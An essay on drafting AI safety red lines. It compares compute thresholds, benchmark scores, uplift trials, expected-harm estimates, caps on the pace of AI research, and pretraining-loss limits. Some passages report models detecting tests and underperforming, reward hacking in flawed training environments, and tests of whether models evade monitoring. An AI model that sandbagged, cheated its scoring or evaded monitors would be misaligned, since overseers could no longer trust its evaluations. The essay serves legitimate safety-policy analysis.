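Nobody can measure an engineered pandemic or a crippling cyberattack before a developer releases the model that might contribute to it, so whoever drafts a red line has to set the threshold on a proxy. For example, xAI counted answers to restricted questions, while OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice.

Every proxy flags some safe models and misses some dangerous ones. Suppose 10 of the next 100 models are dangerous, and a threshold flags 20 models, 8 of them dangerous. It raises 12 false alarms and misses 2 dangerous models. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous models but also causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both kinds of mistake at once requires a better proxy.

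Drafters can base a red line on four main measures: training computation, test scores, uplift and expected harm. Each is closer to the harm than the one before it, and they get harder to measure in roughly that order.

### Training computation

A developer can count the operations in a training run in two ways. One uses the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each combination of a parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and a token (a word or part of a word). A model with 200 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The other way multiplies the number of chips by their actual speed and the length of the run. Ten thousand chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, do about 3 × 10²⁵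 operations.

Both of these training runs would be above the 10²⁵ threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk and below the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law. *What Are Frontier AI Models*, from the Washington think tank Third Way, says computation is the most common way for laws to define a frontier model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, traces the high thresholds in US bills to President Biden's 2023 executive order. California's definition, in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, counts computation from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, which can add abilities it lacked after the original run.

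Computation is a useful measure because it is easy to count and available early. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call it a very imperfect proxy for risk and recommend it only as an initial filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. If the filter flags a harmless model, the result is little more than an unnecessary round of testing. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because it may never undergo the tests that would have revealed the danger.

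In December 2026 Anthropic released figures suggesting that a filter at 10²⁶ operations misses many models. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some took far fewer, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Those below the threshold included models that had advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so California's broad way of counting would not put these models over the threshold. A reply in the thread pointed out that the company's largest models may still have used more than 10²⁶, since the claim covers only "most" models.

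Anthropic had expected training computation to grow faster. In early 2025 it told the academic Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model but that future models would be "much bigger" (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

McCandlish credited much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms. If training efficiency triples every year, as in the illustration in Anthropic's policy, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after and 3.7 × 10²⁴ the year after that. By then, a developer could build an equally capable and equally dangerous model without reaching even the EU's fixed threshold.

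Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the US threshold to 10²⁵. At the same rate of improvement, a tenfold cut offsets only about two years of progress. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than most competitors, so McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more of its models than of theirs, and considers that reasonable. McCandlish also said that this year's incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, fell outside regulation because the rules relied on 10²⁶ alone.

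A cap on single training runs also doesn't cover most of what a large developer does with its chips. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Part of that presumably pays for serving customers and part for experiments, and neither counts towards the size of any one model. According to CSIS, some US bills add a test of the developer's revenue or spending on computation. Such a test would cover a large company that builds powerful models efficiently, but not a small one that does the same.

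California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to assess the definition of a frontier model, including its computation threshold, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and to recommend changes. Annual reviews can probably keep the threshold in line with efficiency gains if the legislature acts on them. But no revision will make computation a good trigger for stopping a release, because two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ greatly in how well they answer questions about viruses or software flaws.

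### Test scores

A test score measures the finished model, so it can reflect dangerous abilities gained through better training methods, which a count of training operations misses. Pretraining loss, which Kaplan (2026) discusses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also measures the model itself, but by how well it predicts text. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Some benchmarks consist of written questions, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. Others are simulations, such as a cyber range, where the model tries to break into a mock company network.

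In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) looked for benchmarks that could support a common threshold for all companies. They required a test to be relevant to the risk, to have independent confirmation, and to be unsaturated, meaning that the best models still score well below the maximum. Many tests did not meet these criteria. The best models scored about 93 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and OpenAI acknowledged that its written questions about biological threats were saturated.

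The cyber range they preferred, which the UK's AI Security Institute uses, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The table gives five models' results on it.

| Model | Released | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
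| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The last two models completed the same number of steps on average, but one finished the attack three times as often. A threshold set at an average of 20 steps would treat them the same way, while a threshold of 5 complete attacks in 10 attempts would stop only one. How a test is scored can therefore matter as much as which test is used.

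Anterola and colleagues still rated this range as unsaturated in July 2026, but the completion rate had risen from zero to 60 percent between two Anthropic models released two months apart, which left little room to measure further progress. A threshold crossing still counts after the test saturates, but the test can no longer show how far beyond the threshold the next model is. A second, higher red line therefore needs a harder test, and someone has to build it before models reach that line.

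The result also depends on how many tokens the testers let the model generate as it works through a range. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. (GPT-4o's result in the table comes from the lower limit.) If a red line doesn't specify the limit, testers can change the verdict by choosing a different one. Specifying it makes results comparable, but a patient attacker can use more tokens than the testers did.

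Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold for cyberattacks. A developer would have to add safeguards once a model completes the whole attack at least once in a fixed number of trials, with a budget of 100 million tokens. They prefer a single success to a success rate such as 5 percent because it is harder to dispute. Higher thresholds would cover discovering unknown software flaws and attacking well-defended networks.

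Their wording has a small flaw. They require the lower end of the confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, to avoid relying on one lucky run. But with the method they name, a single success in ten trials already puts the lower end at about 0.25 percent, so the requirement has no effect. The rule still makes sense without it, because one complete attack proves that the model can carry one out.

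OpenAI classified GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, as High in cybersecurity, added safeguards and started a programme of access for vetted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released the same month, did better on the range, but Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. The proposed common threshold would have required both companies to add safeguards.

Test scores track harm more closely in some subjects than in others. On the cyber range, the model performs the attack itself, though testers give it a fixed way into the network, which a real attacker would have to find. Biology tests are further from the harm because they mostly measure knowledge. GPT-5.5 scored about 52 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, where human experts score 22 percent, yet its documentation described the biological uplift as "modest". A red line at expert-level performance on that test would have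 stopped a model whose practical help was apparently limited.

### Uplift

An uplift trial measures that practical help directly. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers of concern and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can use the AI model. They attempt the same safe stand-in task with the same time limit, and graders score the results without knowing which group each participant was in. The uplift is the difference between the groups' scores. Without random assignment, a higher score in the AI group might only mean that more able people had chosen to use AI.

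Biology has few trials of this kind. In a 2024 RAND exercise by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, teams playing attackers drew up plans with or without help from an AI model. Anterola and colleagues report that the exercise found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. The models tested are now several generations old.

Anthropic's more recent trials gave less reassuring results. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, raised participants' scores on written laboratory protocols to 1.82 times those of the comparison group. In November, Claude Opus 4.5 raised them to 1.97 times. Anthropic had already set its warning level at a doubling, so a score 1.5 percent higher would have reached it. The company judged the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and found that it made more critical errors.

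These trials were small, and the company gave no margin of error, so both the near miss and the later decline could be due to chance. A model may also detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability. Anterola and colleagues still consider Anthropic's trials the biological evidence most relevant to risk, because they cover more of the steps towards a weapon than any written test. But no outsider can repeat them, and companies have no common design for such trials.

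A threshold expressed as a ratio can also be impossible to reach if the comparison group scores too well. Suppose the threshold is twice the comparison group's score. If that group scores 20 percent, the AI group can reach the threshold by scoring 40 percent, but if the comparison group scores 60 percent, even a perfect score is only 1.67 times as high. A developer could therefore make the threshold unreachable, perhaps without meaning to, by choosing an easy task or skilled volunteers. A drafter who specifies a ratio should also specify how well the comparison group must do, or at least set a maximum for its score.

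Uplift on one stage of an attack can also be a poor measure of uplift on the whole attack. An attack with several stages succeeds only if every stage does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Help with a stage that half of attackers already get through can at most double the overall chance, while help with a stage that only one in a hundred gets through could raise it a hundredfold. In biology, the stages that depend on information are mostly the easy ones, and AI already helps a lot with them. The stages that require materials or practical skill are the bottleneck, and Anterola and colleagues would count only uplift on those stages towards a threshold.

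They warn against relying too much on the bottleneck. If an attacker has two independent ways past a stage, each with a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19 percent, so a risk model that assumes a single route per stage understates the danger. Laboratory automation and biological design software are also turning some manual problems into information problems. A trial that found little uplift in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about an AI model connected to automated equipment in 2027.

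Trials also go out of date because developers replace models quickly. Anthropic released all three models in its series within nine months. Recruiting volunteers, running laboratory work and grading it can easily take much of that time, so the developer may have replaced the model before the results are ready. Developers will probably have to run full trials only occasionally and use quick tests in between. This works only if they check from time to time that the quick tests still predict the trial results.

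The concept of uplift is losing its meaning for cyberattacks, because a model that carries out a complete attack alone needs little from the person who starts it.

### Expected harm

A drafter could also set a risk threshold, which limits the expected harm itself. Other industries routinely use such limits. Koessler and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures preventing continued safe flight should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the UK's nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

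Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds. A company that states in advance how much risk it will accept finds it harder to talk itself into accepting more, and it can compare spending on different dangers in the same units. A limit on risk also leaves the choice of safeguards open, so it doesn't lock in today's methods.

Their main objection is that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. A company that needs a low estimate to release a model also has a reason to produce one. Someone must also decide how much harm the benefits of AI justify, and they think regulators should make that decision. They therefore recommend using risk thresholds indirectly, by deciding how much risk is acceptable, working out roughly which capabilities would push risk above that level, and basing most decisions on those capabilities. They say the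 risk threshold should inform the capability threshold but not dictate it.

Anterola and colleagues supply a formula for this. For each type of attack,

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The harm that AI adds is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, summed over all types of attack. Suppose criminals attempt a type of fraud 10,000 times a year, succeed 2 percent of the time and take $50,000 with each success. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 3 percent, the expected harm is $22.5 million, so AI has added $12.5 million. The extra attempts alone would add $5 million, and so would the higher success rate alone. The remaining $2.5 million arises because the extra attempts also succeed at the higher rate.

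A regulator can run the same calculation backwards. If it will accept $5 million of added harm and expects the number of attempts to stay at 10,000, the success rate can rise from 2 percent to at most 3 percent. Testers could then look for the level of capability that produces a rise of one percentage point. But if AI also brings in 5,000 more attackers, their attempts would add $5 million of harm even if the success rate stayed at 2 percent. The capability threshold therefore depends on a forecast of how many people will try.

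Anterola and colleagues applied the formula to cybercrime. They started from other researchers' estimate of its annual worldwide cost, about $500 billion with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divided the total among ten types of attack. For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, they assumed 50,000 attempts a year, with half succeeding and each success costing $4 million. A model like Mythos Preview would add 10 percent more attempts, and 60 percent of these added attempts would succeed, a rate taken directly from the cyber range. The added attacks would cost $12 billion a year. The table gives their totals for all ten types under different kinds of access.

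| Who can use the model | Assumed exposure, with public access as 1 | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with the model's files published | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through an online service | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, with stronger safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Near 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

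The comparison illustrates that the same model can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on who has access to it. Safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, the benchmark borrowed from California's law. An auditor could try to check that by measuring, for instance, how often criminals get through customer vetting.

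The figures deserve little weight, as Anterola and colleagues say. They chose the exposure values without measurements, so the result that vetted access is more than 200 times safer than public access largely reflects their assumptions. When they estimated the chance of completing an attack on a large company a second way, by multiplying the chances at each stage, they got 8.4 percent instead of 60 percent. They left out the use of AI in defence, although nearly three quarters of the total comes from phishing, common malware and similar crimes, where they believe defensive AI is most advanced.

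Their calculation also counts only the additional attempts that AI makes possible and ignores any help to criminals who were already active. In the fraud example, 5,000 extra attempts with a 3 percent success rate would add $7.5 million by that method, compared with $12.5 million if AI also raises the success rate of the criminals who were already active.

The dollar total hardly depends on the capability that the proposed threshold measures. For a model that never completes the cyber range, the added harm is still $49.9 billion, about fifty times the $1 billion benchmark. A limit set at that benchmark would therefore have applied to much weaker models, and it gives no reason to draw the line at the first complete attack. Anterola and colleagues accept that their threshold doesn't rest on the dollar figures and justify it by the visible change from no complete attacks to some. So even in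 the case they consider workable, expected harm did not help set the capability threshold, which is the role Koessler and colleagues proposed for it.

They call cyber workable because better data can correct the estimates. Victim surveys, insurance claims and breach reports show how often attacks happen and what they cost, and a cyber range gives repeatable results on a complete attack. In biology, sophisticated attacks are so rare that the yearly number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed a success rate for the whole process, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but they have no records to check the estimates against.

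The biological tests don't fill the gap either, because each is saturated, lacks independent confirmation or doesn't cover the whole process. Anterola and colleagues therefore describe what a threshold should look like but don't propose a usable one. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a computer would combine the estimates many times to reflect their uncertainty. A model would cross the threshold if it at least doubled the overall chance of success in the 90th-percentile case. The result depends on the estimates for the bottleneck stages, which do not yet exist.

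### A threshold on the pace of AI research

In November 2026 a state review recommended that California gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Recursive self-improvement is when an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Setting a cap requires something to measure, and expected harm is unsuitable because automated research could worsen many dangers at once and has no history from which to estimate any of them. Anterola and colleagues instead propose measuring how fast models improve.

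They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index remains useful as long as some of its benchmarks are unsaturated, and its operators can add new ones. If a company's model scores *C*₁ at time *t*₁ and a later one scores *C*₂ at time *t*₂, the rate of improvement is

*r* = (*C*₂ − *C*₁) / (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

A company crosses the threshold if *r* is at least five times its earlier rate, measured over at least three months. The earlier rate has to come from a fixed period, such as 2024, because a baseline that moved forward each year could hide a steady acceleration.

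They tried the rule on Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's own version of the index. The model scored 161 in April 2026, 134 days after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145. That is a gain of about 43.6 points a year, compared with about 16.4 between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Progress was 2.7 times as fast, well below the rule's threshold of five. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross it.

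The factor of five comes from OpenAI's Critical level for AI research, with "several months" read as three. Anterola and colleagues show that Anthropic's threshold, a doubling over a year, produces the same 12 months of extra progress. They chose OpenAI's version as the common minimum because it requires that gain in a quarter of the time, so a company that crosses it should be willing to admit that something has changed.

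That makes the rule easy to accept and rather weak. A company that advanced at four times its earlier rate for a whole year would gain three extra years of progress, three times as much as either threshold requires, without crossing this one. A second condition on the total gain over a year would catch such a case. Like OpenAI's speed-up test, the rule also gives a late warning.

The hardest part is deciding how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI accounted for 80 percent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half. Researchers who work faster need more computing power to test their ideas, so a company with better AI tools will also buy more chips, and those chips account for some of the acceleration.

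Tadepalli illustrates this with a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computation^0.45. If AI doubles effective labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. If the company also doubles the computation it uses for research, progress doubles. Whether to attribute the whole doubling to AI depends on whether one counts the extra chips as a consequence of AI or as a separate cause, and measuring the models cannot settle that.

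Anterola and colleagues suggest that the cause of faster progress may not matter, because any acceleration leaves less time to prepare for every other danger. A regulator who accepted that could apply the threshold without resolving the dispute, but would have to treat a company that had merely bought more chips the same as one whose models had begun to improve themselves.

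## Pretraining loss as a shared limit

A threshold on the pace of AI research leads to disputes over how much of the acceleration AI caused. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed avoiding this problem with a limit mainly on pretraining loss, a score of how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. The score can be measured without knowing whether people or AI models designed the training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with three objections. Both companies also published loss figures that developers normally keep secret.

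### How the score works

During pretraining, a model reads a very large amount of text and learns to predict each next token by assigning a probability to every possible token. Developers then score the model on text that it did not see in training. The penalty for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is close to zero when *p* is close to 1, and it grows as *p* falls.

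Suppose a model has read "The kettle" and must predict the rest of "The kettle is on the stove", with each word as one token.

| Next word | Probability the model gave it | Penalty, −ln *p* |
|---|---|---|
| is | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| on | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| the | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| stove | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The loss is the average penalty, which is 4.60 ÷ 4, or 1.15. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, here about 3.2. This is roughly the uncertainty of a choice between three equally likely words. If a better model gave "on" a probability of 0.4, the loss would fall to 0.80 and the perplexity to 2.2. OpenAI reports "log-perplexity", another name for the loss.

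Better prediction also means better compression. A computer needs one bit to store a word that the model expected with a probability of one half, and two bits for a word it expected with a probability of one quarter. A model with a lower loss can therefore compress the same text into a smaller file, which is why Pachocki calls language models compressors.

### Pachocki's argument

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) starts from the claim that most AI techniques draw on intelligence gained in pretraining. If so, progress in predicting text is the best single guide to progress in general ability.

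Pachocki infers from OpenAI's own record that new abilities appear as pretraining loss falls. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 reached about 0.91. Models with lower losses reached expert level in cybersecurity, and one at about 0.76 produced notable mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

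Pachocki also expects such models to be harder to supervise, because they will more often recognise that they are being tested and current auditing methods will work less well. One important method is monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Pachocki therefore argues that developers should agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross a limit until they have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

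This argument addresses a gap in the companies' frameworks. A test for help with pathogens can't reveal a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for, but a limit on general ability might still stop the model. However, not knowing which abilities to expect also makes it hard to choose the limit's value. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Without such predictions, there is little reason to stop at 0.70 rather than 0.74 or 0.66.

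Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. The proposal covers frontier developers and names one of the quantities to measure, but it does not specify the testing procedure or who decides. Reaching the limit would lead to a pause, whose length depends on a milestone that nobody has defined.

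Developers may have little time to fill these gaps. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures for METR, the evaluation nonprofit. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After February 2026, it fell seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. At the newer rate, a developer would go from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with nearly three years at the older rate.

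The acceleration could be partly an artefact, because OpenAI measured only 13 models and admits that it used a small amount of test text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the measurement explained the shape of the curve. Don't Worry About the Vase calls that possible but unlikely, and adds that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models split text into tokens.

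### Comparing one company with another

Companies split text into tokens in different ways, which makes their losses per token hard to compare. One model may treat "unhappiness" as a single token, while another splits it into three. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, David Manheim (2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its average loss per token is lower.

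Suppose two companies' models predict a 100-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. The first company splits the passage into 130 tokens and reports a loss of 0.92 per token. The second splits it into 180 and reports 0.67. Under a limit of 0.68 per token, the second company would have to stop training while the first could continue, even though their models are equally good at predicting text.

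Dividing the total penalty by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference. OpenAI employees replied within hours that the adjustment was easy and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal. Manheim answered that a good-faith effort to reach a common rule shouldn't leave rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair. His complaint is about courtesy as well as measurement, but it matters because an agreement between competitors depends on each believing that the other didn't choose the units to its own advantage.

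The companies also test on different text, OpenAI on text from its internal source code and Anthropic on its own data. As Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. A shared limit would require testing every model on the same text, preferably text that an outside tester writes or collects after the models finish training.

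Vladimir Ivanov, a researcher at Aether, has shown that an outsider can do this for models with published weights. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* scores the base versions of 19 models on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all more recent than the models' training data, and adjusts for differences in how the models split text. Scores on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, which partly answers another of Ord's criticisms, that recent OpenAI models may do well on code because they train on more of it. To repeat this on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, a tester would need access to base models that the companies don't release.

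### Progress after pretraining

Kaplan mainly objects that pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model later learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives the figures from *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary by oaoage.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
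| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same pretraining loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. That gap equals almost a year of progress at the rate Anthropic recorded between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Anthropic found the same pattern in its own models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had similar losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

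The industry's history supports Kaplan. The research group Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that growth in the best score on its index accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed over the same period, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 nearly three years later. Anyone who tracked only the loss would have concluded that OpenAI had stopped making progress.

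Pretraining then became important again. Caputo (2025) had warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws built around the scale of pretraining might be out of date because scaling seemed to be reaching its limits. In 2026 OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster. Kaplan's examples all come from the earlier period, when reinforcement learning was new and improving quickly. They show that the loss can fail to reflect a large gain, but not how much it would miss now.

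Ivanov's analysis gives an estimate of how much progress would continue under a cap. For the same 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, Ivanov fitted the equation

capability score = *a* + *b* × loss + *c* × release date

where *c* is the yearly improvement among models with the same loss. It came to 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, and 6.9 ÷ 13.3 is 52 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 35 to 75 percent. If the same ratio held at the frontier, a cap on loss could at most halve the rate of progress. Developers would then need about two years to make the gains they now make in one.

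Halving the rate of progress would be a lot for a single limit to achieve, and Ivanov says it may even be the right amount of slowing. But a red line is supposed to stop something, and models would keep improving under this one. Even if a model was too weak to be dangerous when developers agreed on the limit, later models with the same loss could be dangerous.

The estimate has several weaknesses. Ivanov studied only reasoning models with published weights and cautions that the result may not apply to the leading companies' closed models. The sample is small, and restricting it to one developer's models can change the figure considerably, though 52 percent stays within the margin of error. More importantly, none of these developers was under a cap. A company that could no longer improve pretraining would move people and chips to reinforcement learning, and progress at a fixed loss might then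 be faster than in Ivanov's data.

### How developers might respond to a cap

Kaplan also objects that developers could easily raise the loss without weakening the model, for example by changing the training arrangement, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A bad score is much easier to fake than a good one, and this limit would give developers a reason to fake it.

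For example, a developer could make the model less confident by lowering the probability it gives the correct next word from 0.8 to 0.6 and spreading the rest over other words. The penalty rises from 0.22 to 0.51, but the correct word is still the most probable, so the model's answers need not change. An auditor could look for this trick and reverse it. In a more extreme example from Ivanov, a developer stops a model from ever printing the letter Z. A single Z in the test text then makes the model's perplexity infinite, however able it is otherwise, because the penalty for a token with zero probability is infinite.

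Critics disagree about how serious this is. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, thinks a developer could easily raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Manheim agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial, but thinks the loss of a base model is harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures. Both can be right, because a developer that doesn't know the test text has fewer ways to do badly on it without damaging the model. Keeping the text secret and giving auditors access to the training code would therefore make manipulation harder, though not impossible.

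A model trained on leaked test text would predict that text too well and appear closer to the limit than it was. Leaks usually help the test-taker by raising the score, but here the developer would gain only by using the text to find a way of scoring worse.

Kaplan's other objection is that developers who obey the limit honestly will put more effort into reinforcement learning if they can't improve pretraining. Kaplan considers reinforcement learning more likely to produce models that act against their designers' intentions. The model practises on automatically scored tasks called environments. If the scoring is flawed, the model can get a high score by cheating and learn to cheat elsewhere. Anthropic has thousands of such environments and reports evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

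If this is right, a cap could make each new model more dangerous at a given level of ability. But Kaplan describes the evidence as preliminary and circumstantial, and acknowledges that there is no firm science of alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as their designers intend. Developers were also expanding reinforcement learning long before anyone proposed a cap, so what matters is how much further a cap would push them, which nobody has measured.

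Developers could also use a pause to find better ways of training, a problem that Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, takes from Anthropic's reply. When the pause ended, they might pass several planned limits in quick succession. Stein-Perlman raises a similar concern and would rather limit AI research itself. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) takes that approach, defining the research that a limit on computation would cover.

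### The loss combined with other measures

Kaplan called the loss an "excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and treated the three objections as problems that a complete system of limits would have to mitigate. That position is milder than Faisal's article suggested when it presented Kaplan's reply as a verdict that the limit "won't work". Kaplan also wants developers to track a model's overall capability at the end of training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic plans to share such data with OpenAI and others.

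If pretraining loss is the only measure, the proposal passes just one of the three tests of a good red line. It is measurable, provided developers agree on a common text and score the loss per character, because two testers with the same base model would then get the same number. It fails the test of being hard to game, because a developer can change the result with far less effort than it would take to remove the danger. It is only partly meaningful, because although a lower loss indicates a stronger base model, two models with the same loss can differ by a year's progress, and no value of the loss corresponds to a known harm.

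Adding a limit on overall capability would fix the most obvious misses. Suppose developers had to stop if a model's loss fell below 0.88 or its capability score rose above 140. Of the four OpenAI models in the table, GPT-4.5 would cross the loss limit, o1 and o3 would cross the capability limit, and GPT-4o would cross neither. Crossing either limit has to be enough to trigger the rule, because none of the four models would cross both.

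The combination would also be somewhat harder to game, because a developer would have to distort two measurements. But models can underperform on capability tests too. Adding a capability score also gives testers more to disagree about, because the score depends on which benchmarks it includes.

Pretraining loss complements a capability score mainly because it is available earlier. A developer can calculate it during pretraining, before the model has learned to use tools or carry out long tasks, and can apply the limit to models it never releases. This matters because companies' strongest models are often internal. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese report, Anthropic's chart ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The last has a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, the company's strongest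 released model. A loss limit could have required closer checks on that model before reinforcement learning began. A computation threshold can also apply this early, but a loss limit takes account of training efficiency as well.

These advantages make pretraining loss more suitable as an early-warning line than as a red line. If a low loss triggered only extra testing and tighter security, developers would have less reason to manipulate the loss. The decision to stop could then depend on what the finished model can do and how well people can monitor it.

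The added measures do not yet determine when a pause should end. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or will find out soon. Kaplan's measure of whether models can evade monitoring could eventually help. Developers might agree that work can resume once monitors catch a stated share of the sabotage attempts that testers tell a model to make. They would still have to choose the share and show that a model told to misbehave is a fair substitute for one that misbehaves on its own.

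## Deciding whether a model has crossed the line

Whichever measure drafters choose, someone has to judge from imperfect test results whether a particular model has crossed the line. If a model breaks into a network once, the test shows that it has the ability to do so. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have prompted it badly, stopped it too early or given it the wrong tools.

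### Why absence is hard to show

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its Astra model, treats test results as only a "lower bound" on what the model can do, because better prompts, further training or longer runs might reveal more capability.

How a tester scores refusals can also change the verdict. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge, and the company treats a score of 80 percent as a warning sign. Astra scored 63 percent, but it had declined to answer many questions fully. When OpenAI counted those as correct, the score rose to 90 percent. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores, which would give about 86 percent here (38 right out of 44). Only the first of these scores would clear the model. For its hardest biology tests, OpenAI also runs a version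 of the model that was not trained to refuse.

Small samples also leave doubt about a model's true success rate. If a model succeeds with probability *p* in each independent trial, its chance of failing 30 times in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5 percent. So a model that fails all 30 trials may still have a true success rate of up to 9.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a good approximation of this upper limit. The last column of the table shows what the remaining doubt means if an attacker can try 20 times.

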